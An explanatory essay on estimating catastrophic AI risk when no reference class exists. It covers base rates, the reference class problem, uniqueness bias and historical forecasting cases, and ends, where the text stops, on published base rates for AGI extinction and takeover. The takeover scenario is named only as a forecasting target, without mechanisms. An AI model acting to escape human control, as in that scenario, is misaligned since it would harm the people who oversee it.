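# Reasoning about catastrophic AI risk when there is no reference class

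## What a reference class is and what it means to lack one

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that highly capable artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, whether through misuse, accident or AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Governments, companies and researchers want to know how probable this is. People estimate the probability of most dangers by counting how often they have happened before, a method that works well for car insurance. But no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale, and people disagree about which past events are similar enough to count.

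### Reading a risk off past cases

Suppose a car insurer wants to estimate the probability that a new customer will make a claim next year. It has records of 100,000 policies from last year, 5,000 of which led to a claim. Those policies form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. The share that led to a claim, 5%, is the base rate.

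The insurer can improve its estimate by looking at customers more like this one. If 8,000 of the policies covered drivers under 25, and 800 of those drivers claimed, the insurer's starting estimate for a 22-year-old customer is 10%. If 40 of the young drivers owned the same model of sports car, and 7 of them claimed, the rate for that group is 17.5%. This last figure is less reliable because the group is so small. Two more or two fewer claims would have moved it by five percentage points.

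A base rate usually serves as a prior, the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Say the insurer fits cars with a device that records hard braking. Of the drivers who go on to claim, 30% brake hard often; of those who do not, 10% do. Frequent hard braking is therefore three times as probable in a driver who will claim as in one who will not, and this factor of three is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds:

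posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of three gives odds of 3 to 19, or a probability of about 13.6%. For a driver under 25, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the new odds are 3 to 9, or 25%. The braking record is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the reference class the insurer started with. Rare outcomes also stay rare when the evidence is weak. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of three raises the probability to only about 0.3%.

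A forecaster who starts from the base rate of a reference class is taking the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details and causal mechanisms of the particular case, such as a driver's new job, long commute and unlit road. Many forecasters start with the outside view and then adjust for the details, partly because people who plan using only the inside view tend to underestimate costs and delays.

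### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

An insurer knows what counts as a claim, but published estimates of AI catastrophe refer to at least three different outcomes. Readers often compare these estimates as if they all referred to the same one.

Extinction means that no human beings remain. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovered and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if few people died in its making. A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths, though some studies use a different threshold. A war could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within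 a few generations.

Extinction can never be more probable than existential catastrophe, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. Neither existential nor global catastrophe includes the other, as the tyranny and the war show, so either could be more probable. The probabilities of these outcomes can also differ greatly. A forecaster might give a 10% probability to a global catastrophe this century, think that one in ten such events would end in extinction, and see no other way for extinction to happen. The forecaster's probability of extinction would then be 1%. If a colleague reports 10% for global catastrophe, the two seem to disagree tenfold, though they may hold exactly the same view.

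The historical record also differs between the levels. The Black Death comes close to a global catastrophe, depending on which death toll one accepts and how strictly one applies the five-year limit, but human extinction has no precedent.

### Which class? Reichenbach's rule

The insurer's customer had a 5% risk as a driver, 10% as a young driver and 17.5% as a young driver of a certain car. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, Reichenbach treated probability as a relation between two classes, a reference class A and an "attribute class" B. As the number of cases grows, the share of As that are also Bs approaches some value, and that value is the probability from A to B. Strictly speaking, he held, a single case has no probability, so none of the three figures is the customer's own. We speak as though single cases had probabilities because this leads to useful bets. Someone who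 always bets on the more frequent outcome will be right more often over a long run of cases, even when the cases are of very different kinds.

Any single case belongs to many classes, so we still have to choose one. Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest reference class for which we have reliable statistics". He thought a physician estimating a patient's chance of dying would know which class to use. But in politics, he thought, the trouble people have in choosing a class shows that "the statistical laws of politics are none too well known". The remark applies to any field where nobody has worked out what causes the outcomes.

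The two halves of the rule conflict. As Buchholz (2023) explains in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, every condition that narrows a class also leaves fewer cases in it, which makes its statistics less reliable. At the extreme, the class contains only the case in question. An American court came close to this when sentencing Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers had caught at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount he had smuggled. The court multiplied the one known amount by eight. That judgment did not stand, for lack of "specific evidence", and the next estimate drew on 117 other Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips.

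Those 117 were only one possible reference class. Others were all smugglers at the airport, Nigerian smugglers at every airport, and toll collectors, since Shonubi worked as one on the George Washington Bridge. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) warns that if no principle favours one class over another, each side in court can pick the class that suits it, and statistics lose the objectivity that made them valuable.

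Part of the answer is that many classes are irrelevant. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) amends Reichenbach's rule so that one narrows a class only by features relevant to the outcome. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had earlier defined a feature C as relevant to an outcome B within a class A if the probability of B given both A and C differs from the probability of B given A alone. One should split the class by every feature known to pass this test and by no others. The last digit of a number plate fails it, so an insurer that sorted drivers by that digit would throw away nine-tenths of its data without any benefit. For Shonubi, nationality, trade, airport and period plausibly pass and toll collecting does not. Franklin takes the natural choice to be the class defined by all the relevant features together.

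### When two classes overlap

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics, but sometimes no single class qualifies. Salmon's example is William Smith, a 40-year-old American man and heavy smoker who wonders whether he will be alive in fifteen years. Neither class contains the other, since most 40-year-old men do not smoke heavily and most heavy smokers are not 40-year-old men. The overlap of two classes is narrower than either, but often it is empty or nobody has collected data on it. Without data on the overlap, Reichenbach's rule cannot settle which class to use for Smith.

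Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of men of Smith's age die within a year, that 2% of heavy smokers do, and that nobody has counted deaths among heavy smokers of forty. To cover the risk on a one-year policy paying £100,000 on his death, an insurer would need £1,000 if it went by his age and £2,000 if it went by his smoking. The true rate for people like Smith could also be below 1% or above 2%. Suppose there are 10,000 men of his age, of whom 100 die, and 5,000 heavy smokers, of whom 100 die, and that 200 men belong to both groups. The known rates are consistent with none of those 200 men dying, and also with 100 of them dying, if every death in either group falls among them. The rate for people like Smith could therefore be anything from 0% to 50%.

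Reichenbach's advice for such a case was to gather data on the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, thinks that one can often do better than wait. He proposes a formula for combining the rates r₁ and r₂ of the two classes:

r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]

His example is Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor of his block. Among residents of the south-facing flats 60% own a car, and among residents of the third floor 40% do. The formula gives Robert a 50% chance of owning one, which seems fair. But it combines Smith's two death rates into about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the lower one, because it treats 50% as neutral and so counts two rates well below 50% as separate reasons to expect survival. The formula therefore cannot be right for rare outcomes such as catastrophes.

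A more sensible neutral point is the death rate in the whole population. Suppose it is 0.9%. Then learning that someone smokes heavily raises the odds of death by a factor of about 2.2, from 0.9:99.1 to 2:98. If the same factor holds among men of forty, Smith's odds rise from 1:99 to about 2.2:99, and his probability of dying is roughly 2.2%, higher than in either class. But if most deaths from smoking occur later in life, the factor is smaller at forty. To find out, we need to know something about how smoking kills, because the two separate death rates don't show whether the factor changes with age.

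### Hájek's argument

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek (2007) argued that the problem affects almost every account of probability, not just Reichenbach's, in which the class matters because a probability is defined as a frequency within it. He also argued that the few accounts that avoid the problem have drawbacks too serious to accept.

He considered the main interpretations of probability in turn. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, and someone must first decide how to divide up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, so Smith's probability of dying varies with the evidence used, much as the frequency of death varied with the class he was placed in. Propensity theorists take probability to be the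 tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. But one toss of a coin is an instance of many set-ups (a toss, a toss by this hand, a toss at this speed), and their tendencies may differ.

Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid needing a reference class if they ask only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then they can't object to someone who consistently believes that Smith has a 99% chance of dying this year, and Hájek thinks that such a permissive account gives no guidance. If they also ask that beliefs respect known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, which means choosing a reference class.

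Hájek distinguished the question of what probabilities are from the question of what to do with them. He answered the first by saying that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, Smith has one probability of dying given his age and another given his smoking, but no unconditional probability of dying. This leaves the second question open, because Smith still needs to know which conditional probability to act on when he decides whether to buy the policy.

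Medicine has had a similar dispute. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should read a probability as a credence, a degree of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should inform that belief. The reply applies equally to a researcher who offers a personal probability of AI catastrophe and makes no claim about frequencies, because the researcher must still decide which considerations should inform the estimate.

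### Partial remedies

The smoking example suggests one remedy, which is to choose a reference class of past cases in which the same causal mechanisms were at work. The comments on the forum essay *Multitudinous outside views* include a discussion of a 2020 forecasting question, whether Ghislaine Maxwell would be alive on 1 January 2021. One forecaster started from the death rate for American women of 58, about 0.3%, and objected that a 10% chance of death was far too high. Moving from 0.3% to 10% does take a likelihood ratio of about 37. A second forecaster thought the death tables were a poor place to start, because natural death was not the main risk in her situation. The class of American women of 58 is narrow and has excellent statistics, so it fits Reichenbach's rule well. But if the second forecaster was right, it is the wrong class, because it mostly records natural deaths.

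This remedy requires someone to supply a causal account of the case, which is what the inside view consists of. *Multitudinous outside views* accepts that each reference class depends on a model of the world, so political scientists and demographers will choose different classes when they forecast how long a dictator will live. The outside view is therefore less independent of theory than its advocates sometimes suggest. Franklin allows that judgements of relevance may come from background knowledge instead of data, but wants expert committees or cross-examination to test them.

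Another remedy deals with classes that are relevant but small. Instead of choosing between a small class and a larger one that contains it, a statistician can use both, by pulling the small class's average part of the way towards the average of the larger one. The technique is partial pooling. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × (average of the small class) + (1 − w) × (average of the larger class)

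w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of observations in the small class, and k is the variance within a class divided by the variance among class averages. When observations are noisy and the classes are similar, k is large and the estimate stays close to the larger average. As the classes differ more, k shrinks and the estimate moves toward the small class's own average.

Statistics teachers often illustrate this with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. In course notes from the University of Toronto, Lac Qui Parle County has two readings, 2.42 and 2.77 on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, with an average of 2.60. A model in another set of University of Toronto notes puts the average across counties at 1.31, the variance within counties at 0.637 and the variance between them at 0.096. So k is about 6.6, and w for Lac Qui Parle is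 2/8.6, or 0.23. The estimate is 0.23 × 2.60 + 0.77 × 1.31, or about 1.61. Converted back from logarithms, the average of the two raw readings is 3.6 times the typical radon level, and partial pooling reduces this to 1.35 times. Anoka County has 52 readings and a w of 0.89, so partial pooling hardly changes its average.

Pulling estimates towards the middle corrects a real error. The statisticians Gelman and Hill point out that an analyst who treats each county in these data separately will keep concluding that small counties are more extreme than they are. Insurers make the same correction using credibility theory, which Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes as a way of combining the record of one risk or class with other data. According to *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, actuaries in health, group life, and property and casualty insurance use it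 widely, and several American insurance laws and regulations require it. An actuary would base premiums for the 40 young owners of the sports car on a claim rate between 10% and 17.5%.

Partial pooling needs two things that a novel risk may lack: several comparable classes, whose differences are used to calculate k, and a prior decision about which larger class the small one belongs to. If the small class has no observations, n and w are both zero, and the estimate is the average of the larger class. That is reasonable for an unmeasured county in Minnesota, but for a new kind of event it assumes that the event belongs with the others, which is the point in dispute.

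### Three ways to have no reference class

People who say AI catastrophe has no reference class may mean different things, and the right response depends on which they mean.

People who say a risk has no reference class may mean that the outcome has never occurred. But if 200 dams of a new design have each stood for ten years without a failure, they form a usable reference class, with zero failures in 2,000 dam-years. The observed failure rate is 0%, but that doesn't mean the true risk is zero. We can narrow down the true risk by asking which failure rates would make this record surprising. A rate of one failure per 100 dam-years would make it extremely unlikely, while at one per 10,000 we would expect to see no failures.

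People who say that an event has no reference class may instead mean that the conditions for it have never occurred. In that case there have been no trials, so the absence of past catastrophes is not evidence of safety. There were no nuclear wars in the centuries before 1945, but that is not evidence about how safe a world with nuclear weapons is. *Multitudinous outside views* considers narrower and narrower classes to estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. In his family, his father lived to 70, his grandfather to 82 and his brother only to 46. Dictators seem a better comparison, and dictators of small countries better still. But Kim is the only member of the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. When a class has no other members, one can use a wider class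 and argue that the same causes operate in it, divide the event into steps and look for records of some of them, or ask people who understand how the case works. All three approaches rely on judgement about causes, which more data from the old conditions cannot replace.

Or they may mean that many classes exist and give different answers, as in William Smith's case. Then it makes sense to list the rival classes with their rates, argue about which features matter causally, and check whether the choice of class changes the decision. If Smith would buy the policy at either price, he doesn't need to decide which class is right. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends using several models rather than a single favourite class, though its commenters point out that this doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

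Repetition helps resolve this kind of disagreement. An insurer whose two models disagree about many customers can pick out those to whom one model assigns a clearly higher risk, then track their claims for a year. The group's claim rate cannot match both predictions, so the insurer has to revise at least one model. Nobody can run this test on an event that will happen at most once.

People arguing about AI often treat the three complaints as one. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, which looks like a zero count. But no system has outperformed people at nearly every kind of work and operated beyond effective human control, so most of that record comes from other conditions. There are also many candidate classes, from new technologies in general to encounters between more and less capable species, and their base rates differ widely. Someone who says that humanity has survived every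 technology so far has picked one of those classes and assumed that the conditions under which humanity survived will continue.

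## When a case may be called unique

People can set aside every base rate by saying that the present case is unlike anything before it, and there is good evidence that they do this too readily. Nearly all of that evidence comes from ordinary kinds of projects that people have completed many times, so it may not apply to an event with no precedent.

### The textbook that took eight years

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was leading a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked each member to estimate how much longer the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to recall other teams at the same stage. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that, according to Fox, about 40% of those teams had never finished, and Fox could think of none that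 had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. Fox rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo concluded more generally from psychological research that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and forecast from their plans. In one experiment, people who described in detail where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about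 three days before. *Planning Fallacy*, a review of such experiments, also describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early. They finished one day early and, when asked about previous essays, said they usually did so.

### Uniqueness bias in large projects

The same optimism appears in public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. He argues that if poor data were to blame, the errors would fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improved. He recommends reference class forecasting, which places a new project within the distribution of outcomes from similar completed projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and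 Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it forecast both cost and time better than the most common traditional methods on data from real projects.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, tested whether projects go worse when their managers see them as unique. They approached 365 organisations, 34 of which shared records, and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher (95% confidence interval roughly one to nine), or about 45 points higher for projects rated 10 than for those rated 1. The risk of an overrun of 76% or more reportedly rose from 1% for projects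 rated 1 to 37% for those rated 10, though the paper's regression coefficients imply about 30% for the latter. The ratings were not significantly related to delays.

Leaders gave 59 of the 219 projects a score of seven or more for uniqueness. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared these 59 with 6,219 other projects and found that each had a similar project in the same organisation or industry. Five, for example, were regulatory projects at banks that had done such work before, and other banks were working on the same regulations at the time.

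These results have weaknesses. The leaders rated their projects after they had ended, and a large overrun may well have led some to see their project as unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out, though they think other research suggests that the belief comes first. Projects rated as more unique also tended to have more unknowns in their design, which could raise costs regardless of what the leaders believed. In the main regression, such features had no separate effect on extreme overruns, but the unknowns did in one model in the appendix. The researchers also rejected a claim of uniqueness if they found one similar project. Almost any project would fail that test, and a manager may still be right that a single precedent is a poor guide to cost.

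### From IT projects to events without precedent

The tendency to overrate one's own uniqueness probably carries over to new kinds of event, since nothing in the research suggests that it depends on the subject. That is a reason to examine any claim of uniqueness closely, but a much weaker reason to trust whichever base rate someone offers instead. Reference class forecasting works for railways because there are hundreds of finished railways. Flyvbjerg himself writes that the outside view may miss outcomes that "lie outside all historical precedents", and that a class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. He expects the method to help most with projects that are new to one organisation but use technology others know well.

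Another difference is that we know project planners underestimate costs, so a forecaster who has only their plan can safely raise its estimate. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether people who reason in detail about an unprecedented catastrophe overestimate or underestimate its probability.

Sometimes a distant reference class still helps. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of closing the country's nuclear power stations and storing their waste, when no country had yet closed a whole fleet of reactors as planned. Flyvbjerg told him he had no relevant data. But the official's consultants had put the risk of cost overruns below what Flyvbjerg had measured for roads and railways, which the official thought made no sense for work that would take much longer and that almost nobody had done before. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, to be revised as experience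 grew, and this became national policy. The approach worked because everyone could agree that the differences between the two kinds of project made overruns more likely. With AI, people often disagree about whether the differences from a proposed reference class raise or lower the risk.

### Yudkowsky's argument against stopping at the base rate

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected to the use of base rates to end an argument. A contributor to the forum LessWrong had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, on the ground that beliefs in the coming of a new world had always proved false. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* replies with an argument that has four parts:

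1. People predict their own homework and shopping better when they ask how long it took last time and ignore their plans for this time.
2. This works because there are many past cases, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compares it to drawing another ball from the same barrel.
3. The past events that people compare with self-improving AI are few, and they differ from it far more than one student's essays differ from another's.
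4. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that a forecast about AI will improve if the forecaster picks a class and refuses to hear anything else.

The first premise has good support for the tasks that researchers have studied. The second is Yudkowsky's explanation of the results, and the experiments he cites did not test it, because they did not vary how similar the past cases were. It is plausible, since a record of past essays helps predict the next one only to the extent that the same habits will produce it. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. One forecaster may see AI as another economic acceleration like farming or industry, and another may see it as a change as deep as the origin of life. Yudkowsky calls this dispute "reference class tennis" and suspects people often search for a class that supports what they already believe.

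The economist Robin Hanson, whose forecast from past accelerations Yudkowsky had criticized, objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments, including in their 2008 debate. Hanson thinks inside and outside views differ by degree. An outside view relies on surface features that are widely accepted as useful, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference and more theoretical concepts. He wanted to know how well people had previously predicted things using theoretical concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter pointed out that warning someone that a type of evidence is usually weak is different from refusing to hear it.

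Both of these replies seem right, and neither undermines Yudkowsky's main conclusion. They also fit Kahneman's own advice, which treats the base rate as a first estimate to adjust using what one knows about the case. Project forecasters also make such adjustments, but only with evidence. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments without objective evidence may reintroduce optimism, and *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) asks for strong evidence that a project really is better or worse than past ones. The burden of proof reasonably falls on the person who wants to adjust when everyone accepts the class, as they do for roads in Hong Kong. But if the class itself is in dispute, the person who proposes it should first have to show that the same causes are at work.

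### When the process behind a record changes

In a critique published in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a more specific reason to distrust a past regularity. People adapt their decisions to policy, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another. In the 1960s, for example, economists had data showing that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some concluded that a government could lower one by accepting more of the other. But the pattern depended on what workers and firms expected. Once they came to expect higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

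More generally, a base rate may no longer apply if the process behind it changes, however many cases it rests on. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore prefers studying the causes of growth in machine intelligence to drawing analogies with history. His example of a steady pattern breaking is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each time they pulled a control rod a little further out, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who knew only this record would have expected the same after the next pull, but Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold. The pull had raised the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron to 1.0006, and a chain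 reaction grows instead of dying away when that number is above one.

Fermi could ignore the earlier pulls because he had a theory he could use to predict when the pattern would end. He had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody understands machine intelligence nearly as well. Lucas's critique shows that a regularity can fail, but without a theory like Fermi's, we can't predict when it will fail or in which direction.

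*The Outside View isn't magic* describes how to use a base rate and a theory together. The essay treats the outside view as ordinary induction, most useful for revealing that a model has left something out. One example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Schools that are rewarded for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching more. Once we understand why this happens, we can also say when the law will not apply, which a list of past failures would not tell us. A central bank can aim at national output because no single shoe factory gains by distorting its small part of the figure.

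### The many meanings of "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, went further and proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant reference class forecasting, but he had since heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias, deferring to a large group of experts, giving a prior based on intuition, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He had also heard the same model of AI timelines called both an outside view and an inside view. He worried mainly that people would trust the other methods because reference class forecasting had done well in experiments. Someone who says that AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a dataset, or may just find the idea strange.

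In the discussion that followed, one reader said speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. If people were giving such methods too much weight, the reader thought, it would be better to argue that directly. Another pointed out that even a forecast from ten years of Christmas shopping assumes the eleventh year will be like the others. That is true, but the assumption is much safer for shopping than for AI. Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes, or to most of the other methods when people call them by their own names. Naming the method at least lets a listener ask which class the speaker means, and why.

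### Testing a claim of uniqueness

Every case differs from every other in countless ways, so anyone who calls a case unique has to name a difference that affects the outcome. One manager in the study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues gave the top score for uniqueness to the installation of a warehouse software package in the Czech Republic, though the company already ran the package at nearly 1,000 other sites. The manager explained that the package was new to the country and that no local developers knew it. A lack of developers makes software expensive, whereas the location by itself does not. The company's chief information officer solved the problem by sending developers. When many cases share a difference, data can show whether it matters. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues tested the assumption that IT projects carry the same cost risk as 22 other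 types of project, and rejected it because IT turned out to be riskier.

A claimed difference is also more credible if someone named it before seeing which way it would move the forecast. A person who dislikes a base rate can always find some feature that seems to make it irrelevant, so forecasters should write down the features they think are important before they look up any rates. Fox had already given his discouraging figures when Kahneman asked how their team compared with the others. Fox therefore had a strong motive to find an advantage, and his failure to find one makes his answer more believable.

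The person making the claim should then say how much the difference matters, if possible as a likelihood ratio. By Fox's figures, the team had a 60% chance of finishing, or odds of 3 to 2. Members who believed that their chance was 95%, or 19 to 1, would have needed evidence about 13 times more probable for a team that finishes than for one that gives up. Their good progress in the first year was not such evidence, because Fox was already comparing them with teams at the same stage. Words like "weak" and "strong" can hide large disagreements. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson said it was weak evidence that aliens do not consume stars that we see no stars consumed by them. Someone asked for his likelihood ratio, and another reader suggested probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, which make the evidence about a hundred times more probable on one view than on the other. When the event is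 new, nobody can calculate such a ratio from records, so it has to come from a causal argument, and an honest answer will usually be a range.

Past claims of uniqueness also form a reference class. All 59 such claims in the IT study failed, at least by its strict standard, which is a good reason to doubt the next manager who makes one. It is much weaker evidence against Fermi, who had a calculation and was not trying to sell anything. Using this reference class therefore still requires a judgment about which earlier claims are comparable.

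People should apply the same standard whichever answer they prefer. Suppose someone says that AI is so new that humanity's survival of earlier technologies is not reassuring. If they then treat the fate of less capable species as a close precedent, they should explain why that comparison still holds. Likewise, someone who dismisses warnings because past predictions of doom failed should be equally suspicious of predictions that AI will bring unprecedented prosperity.

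### Greece and the Soviet Union

In July 2012 Citigroup economists put the probability that Greece would leave the euro within 12 to 18 months at about 90%. No country had left before, but the economists had reasons to think Greece was different. Its debts were unpayable, its economy was shrinking fast, and its voters were turning against the terms of its rescue. Greece stayed. Many people again expected it to leave in the summer of 2015, when its banks closed for three weeks and 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but it stayed then too.

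The claim that this crisis was unlike earlier euro crises passes the most obvious test, because the differences were real and could plausibly have caused an exit. It does badly when we ask for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence was if Greece was going to leave than if it was going to stay. A forecaster who started at 10% would need a ratio of 81 to reach 90%. But angry voters, a government short of money and missed deadlines would also be expected if both sides were bargaining hard before a late agreement. The ratio may have been as low as two, which would have raised 10% to about 18%. A single miss at 90% does not prove a forecaster wrong, since such forecasts should fail one time in ten, but the claim misled people more than once.

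Those who expected Greece to leave the euro could also cite a base rate. Governments under similar pressure had often given up fixed exchange rates, as Britain did in 1992 and Argentina in 2002. The reply was another, better claim of uniqueness. Unlike Argentina, Greece had no currency of its own and would have had to create one while depositors emptied its banks. The economist Barry Eichengreen had made this argument about the euro in 2007, before anyone knew which country it would apply to.

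The Soviet Union is harder to judge. In 1985, a low annual probability of breakup was reasonable. The state had existed for over sixty years, no state with nuclear weapons had ever broken up, and people had been wrongly predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917. Moscow had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1989 it let one allied communist government after another fall. This change was important because most of the record of survival came from years when the leadership was ready to use force. If a forecaster had started from 1% a year and thought this restraint 20 times more probable in a state about to break up than in one that was not, the estimate would have risen to about 17%, a large increase that still left survival through the next year much more likely than breakup.

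This is too easy in hindsight, because we choose the difference already knowing the outcome. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, in Baku in 1990 and in Vilnius in January 1991, so a forecaster at the time could fairly have used a much smaller ratio than 20. People who named a cause in advance were sometimes wrong about it too. In a 1970 essay, the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to bring it down.

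### House prices and COVID-19

The base rate was misleading for American house prices. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then the president's chief economic adviser, said in a television interview that the country had never had a nationwide fall in house prices. There had been one in the 1930s, but none on a comparable scale since, and many lenders and investors treated one as almost impossible. Between 2006 and 2012 prices fell by more than a quarter.

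Sixty years of national house prices include only a few lending booms, and none with rules as loose as those of 2005. Lenders were giving large loans to people with small deposits and doubtful incomes, partly because they believed, from the record, that rising prices would cover any losses. This is close to the situation Lucas described, since people's confidence in the regularity helped to change the process behind it. Borrowers with no equity in their homes could keep up their payments only while prices rose, and when prices stopped rising, forced sales added to the fall. The loose lending that set this boom apart was therefore a cause of the outcome. Some people saw the danger early, including the economist Dean Baker, who warned in 2002 that house prices had risen far out of line with rents.

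A wider class would also have shown the risk, because it included the steep falls in house prices in the early 1990s in Japan, Finland, Sweden, Britain and parts of the United States, including southern California. Anyone who set those cases aside had to argue that the American national market was different, usually because it was too large and varied for prices to fall in all its regions together. So the people who relied on the domestic base rate were also claiming uniqueness, and few of them examined that claim as critically as they examined predictions of a crash.

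When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the obvious comparison was with SARS, a related virus that had infected about 8,000 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it. MERS, another relative, had caused about 2,500 known cases since 2012 and never spread widely. There was also reason to be cautious about raising an alarm, because in 1976 the United States had vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. But influenza pandemics had occurred in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 25 years, so the chance of a pandemic in any given year was not remote.

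The relevant difference from SARS was how the virus spread. People with SARS are most infectious well after they fall ill, so isolating the sick was enough to end the outbreak. By late January 2020 there were reports, which some experts disputed, that people were passing on the new virus before they had symptoms. Confirmed cases had already passed the total for SARS. Suppose that one in twenty new respiratory outbreaks of this kind becomes a pandemic, and that this evidence was ten times as probable for an outbreak that would become one as for an outbreak that would not. The probability of a pandemic then rises from 5% to about 34%. A forecaster could have reached that figure without calling the virus unprecedented, and a one-in-three chance of a pandemic justifies buying masks and expanding laboratories. Many people who thought such warnings were exaggerated compared the virus with seasonal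 flu, a class with excellent statistics. But most people have some immunity to seasonal flu, and nobody had encountered this virus before.

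## Past events proposed as base rates for AI catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Freitas-Groff collected dozens of possible base rates for a catastrophe caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. His estimates of the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of this range comes from choices about which records to use and how to average them.

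### How Freitas-Groff built his estimates

He looked at human extinction and at what he calls takeover, the share of the resources otherwise available to people that AI would come to control. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, while takeover is broader in one respect, because it includes cases where AI runs most of the economy to everyone's benefit. He expects the existential risk to lie between his figures for the two.

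For each outcome, he estimated the risk over ten years, fifty years, and the whole life of the invention. His headline range uses the fifty-year figures. Several of those figures cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they fit a 2070 deadline only if it arrives almost immediately.

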